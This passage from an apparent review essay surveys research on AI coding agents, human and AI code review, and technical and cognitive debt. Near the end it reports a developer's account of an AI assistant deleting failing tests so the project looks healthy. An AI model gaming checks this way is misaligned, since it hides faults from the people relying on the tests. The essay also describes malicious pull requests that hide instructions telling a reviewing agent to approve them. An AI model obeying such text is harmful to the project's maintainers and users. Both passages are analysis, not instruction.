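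The evidence is clearer that people respond to failures they can see. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) inserted small bugs into correct AI-written code and analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory programming course. The course warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and failing tests showed them when something was wrong. Students often fixed these bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when a problem with their prompt had led the AI to produce faulty code. Their task was much easier than that of a reviewer facing a silent defect, who must first suspect that something is wrong.

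### How well people judge tests and patches

One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees proposed that people review the tests when there is too much code to read. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) suggests this may not be easy. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks a given rule, and tests use assertions to decide whether a program passes. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions with correct and incorrect AI-written assertions.

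Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion did not remove duplicates, so it would reject the correct answer if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Across faulty assertions, participants took 97 seconds on average to accept one and 123 to reject one. When ten other programmers talked through their reasoning, they were wrong in 7 of the 12 judgments that relied at least partly on intuition.

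GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old models, wrote the assertions. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but the study measured how well people recognise mistakes, and the remaining ones could be easier or harder to spot. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy in this experiment, although it seemed to help in the study of silent defects. The two studies used different tasks, and the silent-defects study had small groups of beginners and advanced programmers, so it isn't clear how much experience helps in general.

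Explanations from the AI didn't solve the problem. Kaufman and Murali found that adding a plain-language comment didn't make participants more accurate overall, even when it described the assertion exactly. Comments that left out part of the rule made them less accurate than exact comments did and more confident than no comment did. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, for short and long code and at every level of experience. Participants still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare it with the AI's explanation.

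Professional developers don't always agree on whether a fix is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 machine-generated fixes. Five developers judged each fix, and all five agreed on only 62% of them. These reviewers didn't maintain the projects, so they had to infer some of what the software was supposed to do. Written criteria may help reviewers agree. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), three researchers gave more consistent verdicts when they judged fixes by a shared list of requirements. This shows only that they applied the same standard, which could still miss something.

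Reviewers also care about qualities other than correctness. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. They analysed the answers of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations and how easy the code was to understand in 36%. Clear code is easier to maintain and check, so clarity is a good reason to prefer one working fix to another. The researchers had confirmed that both fixes worked, so the study didn't test whether people would choose a clear but faulty fix over a messy one that worked.

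### Whether people review AI-written code differently

After each choice, Iannone and colleagues falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes. Some participants switched to that fix and a few admitted their bias, but most ignored the information when explaining their decision. Distrust of AI therefore changed some participants' preferences even though they had no new evidence about the code.

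Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled sections, up to 60% longer for the more complex code. However, their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers read the labelled sections no more thoroughly, although many reviewers said they did.

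Eye movements are an indirect measure of thoroughness, and the researchers didn't record how many faults people found, so the extra time may have helped in ways the study couldn't detect. The study does suggest that labelling code as AI-written attracts reviewers' attention but doesn't help them direct it.

Reviewers filled that gap with their own expectations. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for problems with style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Either approach could miss faults the reviewer wasn't expecting. Fourteen of the 32 also used the prompt, which the researchers had included in the label. Some read it as a description of the code, and others compared the two to check whether the AI had done what the developer asked. That comparison is a good way to find misunderstood instructions, but it helps less with design decisions because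 the prompt leaves those open.

People sometimes examine AI-written code closely. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of creative programming, 16 participants had an AI write their implementation, and 11 of them then examined the code by hand to judge its quality and check that it followed their intended approach. They could compare the code with their own idea, whereas the participants looking for silent defects had to learn what the code should do from a written brief.

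### What short tasks leave out

The experiments above can show how a check fails, but they don't measure the share of faults that developers miss at work. Dissanayake and colleagues' results depended heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in a program that merged overlapping classes in a schedule. The program also merged classes when one began exactly as another ended, because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall fix rate would have been much higher if all six defects had been like the refund error, and much lower if all six had been like the scheduling error.

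The experiment's conditions could make people seem either worse or better at reviewing than they are. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and a serious one would have got more attention. Developers at work may also know their software well and have colleagues and other tests to rely on. But the experiment may also have made defects easier to catch, because it put a silent defect in one in every three tasks, warned people about the limits of the checks and asked them to review only a single function. At work, a developer who has merged fifty sound changes in a row has less reason to expect a fault in the next one.

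Large projects can also contain faults that a single function can't. For example, two pieces of code may each work correctly but make different assumptions about who has permission to see a record. A reviewer has to know about both pieces to find the fault, and one of them may not appear in the diff. Some reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' study thought AI mistakes were more likely where parts of a system meet. The study's review task didn't include any such connections, because each file stood alone.

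Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews are closer to this kind of work, but those developers also delegated mostly small tasks, and nobody counted the faults they missed. Experienced developers in the interviews used these shortcuts on real software, and the experiments show how similar checks can fail, but neither kind of study shows how often the shortcuts let a serious fault into a large system.

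The experiments also had correct answers. The brief for the refund task contained the rules, so a careful participant could check the code against them. The developer reviewing the export feature has no written rule about how long to keep the files, and every line of the code may do what the agent intended. To object, the developer has to notice that the software keeps the files and then decide how long it should keep them.

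## Larger volumes of code, AI reviewers and the case against human review

On many teams, a colleague reads a change before it merges and might catch a problem that the developer missed in an agent's work, such as an export feature that never deletes its saved files. Coding agents make this second check harder by giving people more code to review. They can also review code themselves, and at least one researcher argues that they should now do nearly all of the reviewing.

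### What review before merging is for

Code review became a formal discipline in 1976, when Michael Fagan described a process at IBM that ran from planning and preparation through inspection to follow-up. Teams now mostly use a lighter process in which a colleague reads the diff, comments, and approves the change or asks for revisions. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) draws on studies at Microsoft and Google to list four goals of review: finding faults, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge within the team, and keeping everyone aware of changes to the code. Reviewers may also check that a change fits the system's design, and they become partly responsible for it when they approve it.

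Code review is worse at finding faults than its reputation suggests. Researchers at Microsoft found that most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about what the author intended. A later paper on the company's reviews concluded that they rarely caught deep errors in logic. Monperrus uses both results to argue against human review, but they are weaker evidence against using it for design decisions. A colleague who asks "Do we want to keep these files?" is questioning the intent behind code that works as the agent meant it to, and reviewers seem to be fairly good at asking such questions.

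Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, according to Monperrus, and authors often wait more than a day for a useful response.

### More pull requests for the same reviewers

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Forty-five percent said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

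CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if employers believe their reviewers can't keep up. The answers are also respondents' impressions, and impressions of how AI affects speed can be badly wrong.

In the survey, 82% said developers at their organisations still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it merged. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how much of the system it could break. A reviewer who understood the intent of the export feature but not every detail could easily approve it and overlook the missing deletion.

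### Whether agents make reviewers less careful

Research on automation complacency predicts that reviewers will check less after seeing a long run of sound code from agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing 11 measures of behaviour before and after agents arrived, among 669 developers working on 103 code repositories. As predicted, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

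The same thing happened in repositories without agents. Awan also followed 228 developers in such repositories and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in the group without agents from the change in the group with them. Suppose the average review has four comments before agents arrive and three afterwards. A before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that agents caused the drop. But if reviews in the other repositories also went from four comments to three over the same period, something else was probably responsible, and the estimated effect of agents is zero.

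Awan concludes that the decline in review reflects a wider change in software development. The decline is therefore not good evidence of complacency among teams using agents. The conclusion also casts doubt on any study that compares reviews before and after a team adopts agents without looking at other teams. The quality of review still seems to have declined in both groups.

The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without agents, and if the comparison group didn't use them. The second condition is hard to meet because a developer can use an assistant privately and submit the result under their own name. A repository with no visible agent activity may therefore still contain plenty of AI-written code. If AI made reviewers laxer in both groups, the method would subtract part of the effect it was meant to measure. The study also covers only formal review,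 so it can't show whether developers read their own agent's code before submitting it.

The largest change that seemed to come from agents was in pull request descriptions, which grew by 76.8%. Testing also increased somewhat, while developers' coding effort stayed stable. Awan sees this as developers documenting and testing more. Some probably do, but agents readily write long descriptions and extra tests, so the figures may partly reflect what agents tend to produce.

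### Code written and software finished

Chen and Stratton used the same basic method to study companies. Their data on code, project records and calendars come from Jellyfish, whose product tracks the activity of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some than at others, so the researchers could compare firms that had adopted agents with firms that hadn't yet or never did.

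They measured output by counting resolved "issues", the units of work that teams track in a program called Jira. A team marks an issue as resolved once the work is running in the live product, so resolved issues are a much better measure of useful software than lines of code. A team could still resolve the same number of issues while making each one bigger, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that issues had grown.

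The August 2026 version of the paper covered 718 firms up to March 2026. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, gives the paper's detailed figures on review. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November revision that covers 655 firms up to August 2026.

| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
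|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

(The August version measures review time until the change merges, and the November version until someone approves it.)

Finished work has grown by much less than code, but the claim in October news coverage that agents produce no more software now looks too strong. The August version ruled out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that limit. Firms may be getting more out of agents as the tools improve, or the new sample may differ from the old one.

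In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) report a similar gap outside these firms. They find that AI has a large effect on writing code but a smaller one on releases. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total usage didn't rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means roughly that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, producers would use only about 2.5% more of it relative to human work, because each depends on the other. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software, which Chen and Stratton cover, and that some of the missing releases may come later.

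### What the extra time in review means

At the Jellyfish firms, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled after agents arrived. In the November version, waiting time and active review time each rose by nearly 60%. The increase in active review time makes it less likely that changes were only sitting in a queue, although activity records can't show how much of that time anyone spent reading. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved labour from coding, which fell by 22.7%, to review, which rose by 43.4%.

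Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks that review works as a safeguard under heavy load, and that the gap between code written and software finished exists partly because reviewers caught faults and sent the code back. His evidence is that the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

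This interpretation is reasonable, but the extra comments support it less than they seem to. According to Slashdot, AI reviewers wrote 23.3% of all review comments at these firms. Suppose a firm's pull requests received 100 comments before it adopted agents and 135 afterwards. If AI wrote 23.3% of the 135, or about 31, people wrote the other 104, hardly more than before. This calculation is rough, because the share of AI comments may have differed at firms that had just adopted agents, and the 35% increase may not count AI comments at all. The growth in requests for changes and in active review time is better evidence that people were working harder.

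Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for records of serious failures. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages, and that the company then began to require a senior engineer's approval for all such code.

Neither Awan nor Chen and Stratton found that agents made formal review more careless. Reviewers in Awan's study did become more permissive, but Awan found no effect of agents on review once the general trend was subtracted. Chen and Stratton found that agents made review more demanding at commercial firms.

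Employers have a strong incentive to speed up review. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and found that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stayed at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review sped up as fast as coding. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions. Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because people who already know the code do 82.8% of reviews, and new employees don't know it yet.

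### AI reviewers

Teams can instead have AI review the code. An AI reviewer reads the diff, usually with some of the surrounding code, and comments on the pull request. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform. About four fifths of the Jellyfish firms had adopted some form of AI review, but people still did most of the reviewing. According to Slashdot, AI handled only 10.8% of pull requests.

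In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. 82% said that people still read most or all AI-generated code, so evidently many organisations use both kinds of review. Nearly three quarters said that a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged, which catches false alarms but not the faults the AI reviewer missed.

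To judge an AI reviewer, a team needs to know what share of real faults it finds and how many of its warnings are false. Both figures matter, because a reviewer that objected to every line would find every fault and be useless. Companies often report something else. In *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*, Jellyfish compares 18 of its own developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot with 54 who didn't:

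| Over 53 days in early 2026 | Bugbot users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Average lines per pull request | 268 | 1,481 |
| Share with changes requested | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Typical time to complete | 17.8 hours | 5.5 hours |

Bugbot users opened twice as many pull requests, but multiplying the first two rows suggests that they submitted less than half as much code per person. Their changes also took three times as long to complete, which Jellyfish attributes to human reviewers having more pull requests to get through. Small changes are easier to review, so Bugbot users may well have had better habits, but they may have had those habits before they started using Bugbot. The comparison doesn't show whether Bugbot found any faults that a person would have missed.

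Monperrus offers more direct evidence that AI can review code, but much of it is old. The two papers he relies on for the general quality of AI review are from 2022 and 2023. Current models are far stronger, so those papers probably understate what AI reviewers can do, by an unknown amount. He also cites the high scores of recent agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, but somebody has already reported those problems, so the scores don't measure whether an agent can notice a problem without being told, as a reviewer must. His evidence on security is more recent and includes benchmarks from 2025 in which models outperformed traditional tools at finding vulnerabilities.

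Most organisations couldn't supply the missing figures. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked how many defects reached production, while 30% said theirs tracked how much AI processing they used. A company that doesn't know how many defects its human reviewers miss can't tell whether an AI reviewer misses fewer.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review at lower cost. In his view, companies should stop requiring people to approve routine changes, instead of trying to help them review faster.

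In his view, people are at a disadvantage as reviewers because they read only the diff, while an agent can take in the complete files, all the tests, the history of each function and the documentation. A person who finds a problem describes it in a comment and waits, but an agent can write the fix, run the tests and finish the review, and it is equally attentive at any hour. It can also explain each change to anyone who asks, which may spread knowledge better than a hurried remark from a senior colleague.

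He is most critical of the arrangement most companies have chosen, in which an agent writes the code and a person must review it, and calls it "a dead end". Agents can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code that contain a subtle error, and people are bad at finding it by reading. They approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, people have less time to review each change, so review becomes a formality. The company then loses the speed that agents offered without gaining any real assurance.

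Monperrus argues that human review loses value as AI review improves, because a human reviewer has fewer faults left to find but still costs as much and takes as long. He believes that for routine changes, human review already costs more than it is worth.

He would replace it with an independent agent that checks and approves every change, along with test coverage requirements and security scans. People would no longer have to review every change, but they would step in when an agent was uncertain or a change crossed a set risk threshold. They would also keep responsibility for architectural decisions with lasting consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given.

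Monperrus presents no new data, and Chen and Stratton's results support only half of his case against human review of agents' code. The review queue grew, as he predicted, but reviewers took longer and sent more changes back, so review didn't generally become a formality. To support his claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, he cites a 2015 paper that long predates such code. His argument is stronger on individual changes. The experiments with silent defects showed how easily people approve faulty code that passes its tests, and many of LeadDev's respondents admitted that they didn't follow every detail.

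CodeRabbit already works roughly as Monperrus recommends. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that "most of our low-risk and low-impact changes ship without a human review". The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person must review their changes until their record improves. Gill thinks any change to payments, permissions, database structure or shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that part of the system, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

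This design is sensible because it involves assessing the risk of a change and checking what happens afterwards. But CodeRabbit sells AI review, so it has a strong incentive to present its own use of AI review as a success, and Gill gave no figures for how many faults got through. A company whose engineers build review tools may also be unusually good at sorting risky changes from safe ones. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said their reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

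### Faults that writer and reviewer share

A reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the author. If the same model, or a similar one, writes and reviews the code, it may miss the faults it tends to produce. Monperrus acknowledges this and suggests using several agents built on different models and requiring them to agree, with specialised models for security.

The benefit of adding AI reviewers depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of changes contain a serious fault and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults it can detect. If it can detect every kind of fault, 2% of changes are still faulty after one review and 0.4% after a second, independent one. If no current model can detect half of the faults, 6% of changes are still faulty after one review and 5.2% after a second, and adding more AI reviewers can never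 bring the figure below 5%. A company should therefore measure the overlap before it relies on agreement between models.

Human reviewers tend to miss different faults than a model does, so a person who catches fewer faults overall can still find some that the model missed. People also share blind spots with each other, and a tired colleague may miss what the author missed. A company could measure how much human review adds by having people review a sample of the changes that agents have approved.

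Agent reviewers also create a risk that human reviewers don't. Someone who submits a malicious change can include a comment or variable name with hidden instructions that tell the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists. The risk matters most for public projects that take code from strangers, which he thinks also have the most to gain from automated review.

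### Requirements no agent was given

Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. This exception may be much larger than he suggests, because nearly every feature request leaves design decisions open and the agent often lacks the information to settle them. The export feature would probably pass an agent's review, because the code matches the request and the tests pass. The change would reach a person only if an agent detected that a requirement was missing, and agents tested in 2026 were poor at identifying information they hadn't been given.

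A risk threshold would catch some of these cases. A rule that a person must review anything that exports customer data would be enough for this feature. Such rules work for dangers that somebody has anticipated.

He also argues that companies should deal with decisions that affect privacy or fairness when they write the requirements and when they monitor the finished product. He would similarly leave architecture to design documents and dedicated reviews. That makes sense for choices people know they are making. But an agent makes many of its choices while it writes the code, after the requirements are finished, and the diff may be the first place anyone could see them. A company that drops review of the diff needs another way to bring those choices to a person's attention.

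Teams also need to settle who is accountable for an agent's decisions. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Holding the requester responsible is fair only if they had a realistic chance to learn what the agent had decided.

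### Keeping people who know the code

People also learn a system by reviewing changes to it. Monperrus concedes that without human review, teams would lose some of the informal conversation that spreads knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Agents can explain the code on request, but developers have to know about a change before they can ask about it.

The loss could eventually weaken the reviews he wants people to keep. High-risk changes need reviewers who understand the surrounding code, and such people do most of the reviews at the Jellyfish firms. If these engineers stop reading routine changes, they will know less about the system when a high-risk one arrives. A company that measures only the time or money it saves by dropping review would miss this loss of understanding, often called cognitive debt. It could limit the loss by having each engineer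 keep reading some routine changes to the parts of the system they own, even when an agent has approved them.

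## What unreviewed decisions cost later

An unreviewed decision causes problems only when the agent chose badly, or when someone later has to change or defend the code and can't find out why it works as it does. In the export example, the company is harmed when a salesperson leaves with the customer list. It may have a second problem when an engineer wants to delete the old files and can't tell whether another part of the system relies on them.

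Most research on these costs compares work done with and without AI. This doesn't isolate the effect of skipping review, because many people who use AI read what it writes. Some experiments report separate results for careful and careless users, but the participants chose how careful to be, so the careful ones may have differed in other ways too.

### Code that is harder to change

Technical debt is a shortcut in design or code that saves time now but makes later changes harder. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Asked which problems they had met in AI-generated code, 68.6% of respondents chose overly complex implementations, 46.0% chose code that was hard to maintain, and 43.1% chose duplicated code. One respondent had to edit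 six places to change one value in a six-stage approval system whose first version AI had written. Another's team spent two days debugging an AI-written module before rewriting it from scratch.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had struggled to find the reason behind a piece of AI-generated code. This complaint is the most closely tied to unreviewed decisions. A developer can ask a colleague about an odd choice, but if the agent made the choice and nobody noticed, there may be no one who can explain it.

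Although 44.5% of respondents mostly or completely trusted AI-generated code without modification, 89.8% said they always or often verified it before use. But in interviews, one developer with a year or two of experience admitted to occasionally pushing AI-generated code to a project without adequate review. Another had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing them, still hadn't got to every file.

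These problems are self-reported rather than measured, and the survey's wording may have encouraged respondents to report them. Several questions asked whether AI "may" cause a certain kind of harm, and agreeing that it may is a weak claim. Jahan and colleagues also asked for examples of AI reducing technical debt, and 46 of the 118 usable answers described cleaning up existing code. They point out that a problem somebody fixes promptly never becomes debt.

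*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents' design decisions affect their later work on the same program. It contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the program it has already built. The requirements describe only what the program should do and leave its internal structure to the agent. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and later has to support other programming languages. If it wrote the rules for Python into every part of the tool, it has to rewrite much of its code.

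The researchers tracked "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They weighted each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 120, and six small ones that weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 120 out of 240, or 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the big function, and it grows to 18 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%. If the agent writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 40%.

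Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and those projects deteriorated less often over time. When prompts asked for better code, the agents' code started cleaner but then got worse at about the same rate.

The agents in SlopCodeBench worked without a reviewer and began each stage with no memory of the earlier conversation, so the experiment is a reasonable model of unsupervised work but a poorer guide to projects with maintainers. The comparison with human code is also loose, because the agents built new programs in a few stages while the open-source projects had developed over a long time. Concentrated complexity is not always a problem, since such code was slightly easier to change in Sagenschneider's experiment. The average cost of a stage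 in SlopCodeBench more than doubled between the first and the last, but the agents were also working on larger programs by then.

### What happened in established projects

The damage is much harder to find in real projects. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) followed 74 open-source Java projects for six months before and after they visibly adopted coding agents, and compared them with 77 similar projects that hadn't. They counted architectural smells, which are patterns in the links between parts of a program that tend to make it harder to maintain. For example, two packages may depend on each other, so developers can't change one without considering both.

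Projects that adopted agents grew by 12.8% more than the others, but their number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%). Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement because the old smells were all still there. The 1.1% estimate is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise.

The researchers summarise an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, which seems to show the opposite. There, warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. But the amount of code also rose by 28.6%, so there were barely more warnings per line. The growth in complexity is better evidence of a decline in code quality. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between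 parts. That would explain both results, though nobody has tested it.

Code changes also rarely broke rules about dependencies. Ghimire and Damian looked at 7,480 changes to code covered by such rules and found new violations in 0.29% of the changes with visible signs of an agent and 0.16% of the rest. With only 14 violations in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Borg and colleagues (2025) tested maintainability more directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI, and others then built on the resulting code. According to Jahan and colleagues, the experiment found no significant difference in how well the second group did between code written with AI and code written without it. The AI tools dated from 2025 or earlier, and each person in the first group added only one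 feature, so small problems had little time to accumulate.

These null results are evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim that adopting agents ruins a codebase quickly.

Larsen and Moghaddam's results don't rule out damage that appears more slowly. Their data end six months after adoption, and some of the largest projects are missing because the analysis tool ran out of memory. Their method also measures only the links between parts of a program, so it would miss an export feature that keeps customer files forever.

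### Security and operations

Some bad choices do no visible harm until an attacker finds them or the system comes under load. An agent's actions can do harm sooner. If it deletes a file, for example, the file is gone before anyone reads the diff.

Two of Jahan and colleagues' respondents gave short first-hand accounts of such problems. One reported that an assistant had deleted a suite of failing tests. Deleting them makes the project look healthier but can let through any fault they would have caught. The other described AI-generated code that duplicated the logic for tracking an application's current data, which caused intermittent synchronisation bugs for several weeks. Such faults are hard to find because the program works most of the time and each copy of the logic can look correct on its own.

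Such accounts, which the researchers couldn't verify, show how an unexamined choice can cause trouble but not how often it does. The outages that one engineer described to Chen and Stratton are the same kind of evidence.

Most measurements of vulnerabilities cover code as the model wrote it. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a large 2025 comparison by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, which found AI-generated code more prone to vulnerabilities than human-written code, and an older comparison of AI tools, which had mixed results. Neither shows how many vulnerabilities survive review and reach users, and current models may do better than the ones tested.

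Developers' own reports are a poor guide to how common vulnerabilities are, because a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years, whereas duplicated code annoys a developer every week. In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 35.0% of respondents ticked "security issues in infrastructure setup" on a list of problems they had experienced, but when the researchers asked for an example of AI causing trouble, only 4 of 109 usable answers involved security.

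### Lost understanding

Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes cognitive debt as the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software, as distinct from technical debt, which is in the code itself. No one person needs to understand all of a large system, but the team must collectively understand enough to change it safely, coordinate their work and answer for the result. Developers used to gain some of that understanding by writing the code, because they had to work out what it should do. They can skip that step when they accept an agent's version.

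*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' discussions, defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. This refinement is useful because not knowing how a piece of code works does no harm if nobody ever needs to know. Practitioners described noticing the gap when they had to change or explain the code, so a team can build up a large debt without being aware of it.

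Researchers have tried to measure cognitive debt mainly by testing individuals on code they have just produced. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method by themselves and another with an AI chat assistant. They only read the description of a third. The researchers then secretly planted faults in all three pieces of code, using a prepared solution for the third, and asked participants to find them:

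| Code | Faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. Memory seems to explain part of why they understood their own code better than the AI-assisted code. They said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the AI-assisted code.

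The loss looks small next to the time saved. Participants took about 25 minutes on average to write a method themselves and 15 with AI, then later spent an extra 30 seconds looking for faults in the AI-assisted code. At that rate, they would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the ten minutes they had saved, not counting the effect of the extra faults they missed. But these were single methods that participants had finished earlier in the same session, and several participants expected the gap to widen with larger tasks. People who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task also did significantly worse. One participant described accepting a solution as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self.

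*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues) reports a similar pattern among 69 students, researchers and professionals, who had up to 75 minutes for each of two tasks. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task but correctly answered 87.5% of questions about the finished code, compared with 100% without AI. Participants using AI may also have had more code to remember because they got further.

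Participants in both experiments could use chat assistants, and the effect may be larger when an agent edits the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, without telling them that they would be tested afterwards. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

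Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about what their code contained and did. Everyone then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did little better than the others despite starting with better code, and they did worse than the others when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code.

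How students reviewed the agent's edits seemed to affect their comprehension. The six who let edits through by typing their next prompt averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The second group also knew more about web development beforehand, so reviewing may not account for the whole difference. Both groups averaged lower than the students who had used the chatbot.

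Taking the agent away is a severe test, because a developer at work would usually still have it. The result matters most for problems that the agent can't solve or that a person has to judge. The students also had no reason to care about the game after the session.

Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. None of the experiments above measured the cognitive debt Storey describes, which builds up across a team over months. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer by testing 16 developers' understanding of a project after three successive changes. But the study compared two interfaces, and all the developers used an agent, so it can't show how much understanding they lost by using one. Latif and colleagues also looked at developers individually, treating their ability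 to explain, modify and repair generated code as a sign of the debt. The evidence for cognitive debt in teams still comes from developers' own reports.

### Skills that developers don't build

Cognitive debt is tied to a particular system, so developers leave the debt behind when they change jobs, but they take their skills with them. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills they already had, whereas developers who delegate unfamiliar work may never learn to do it.

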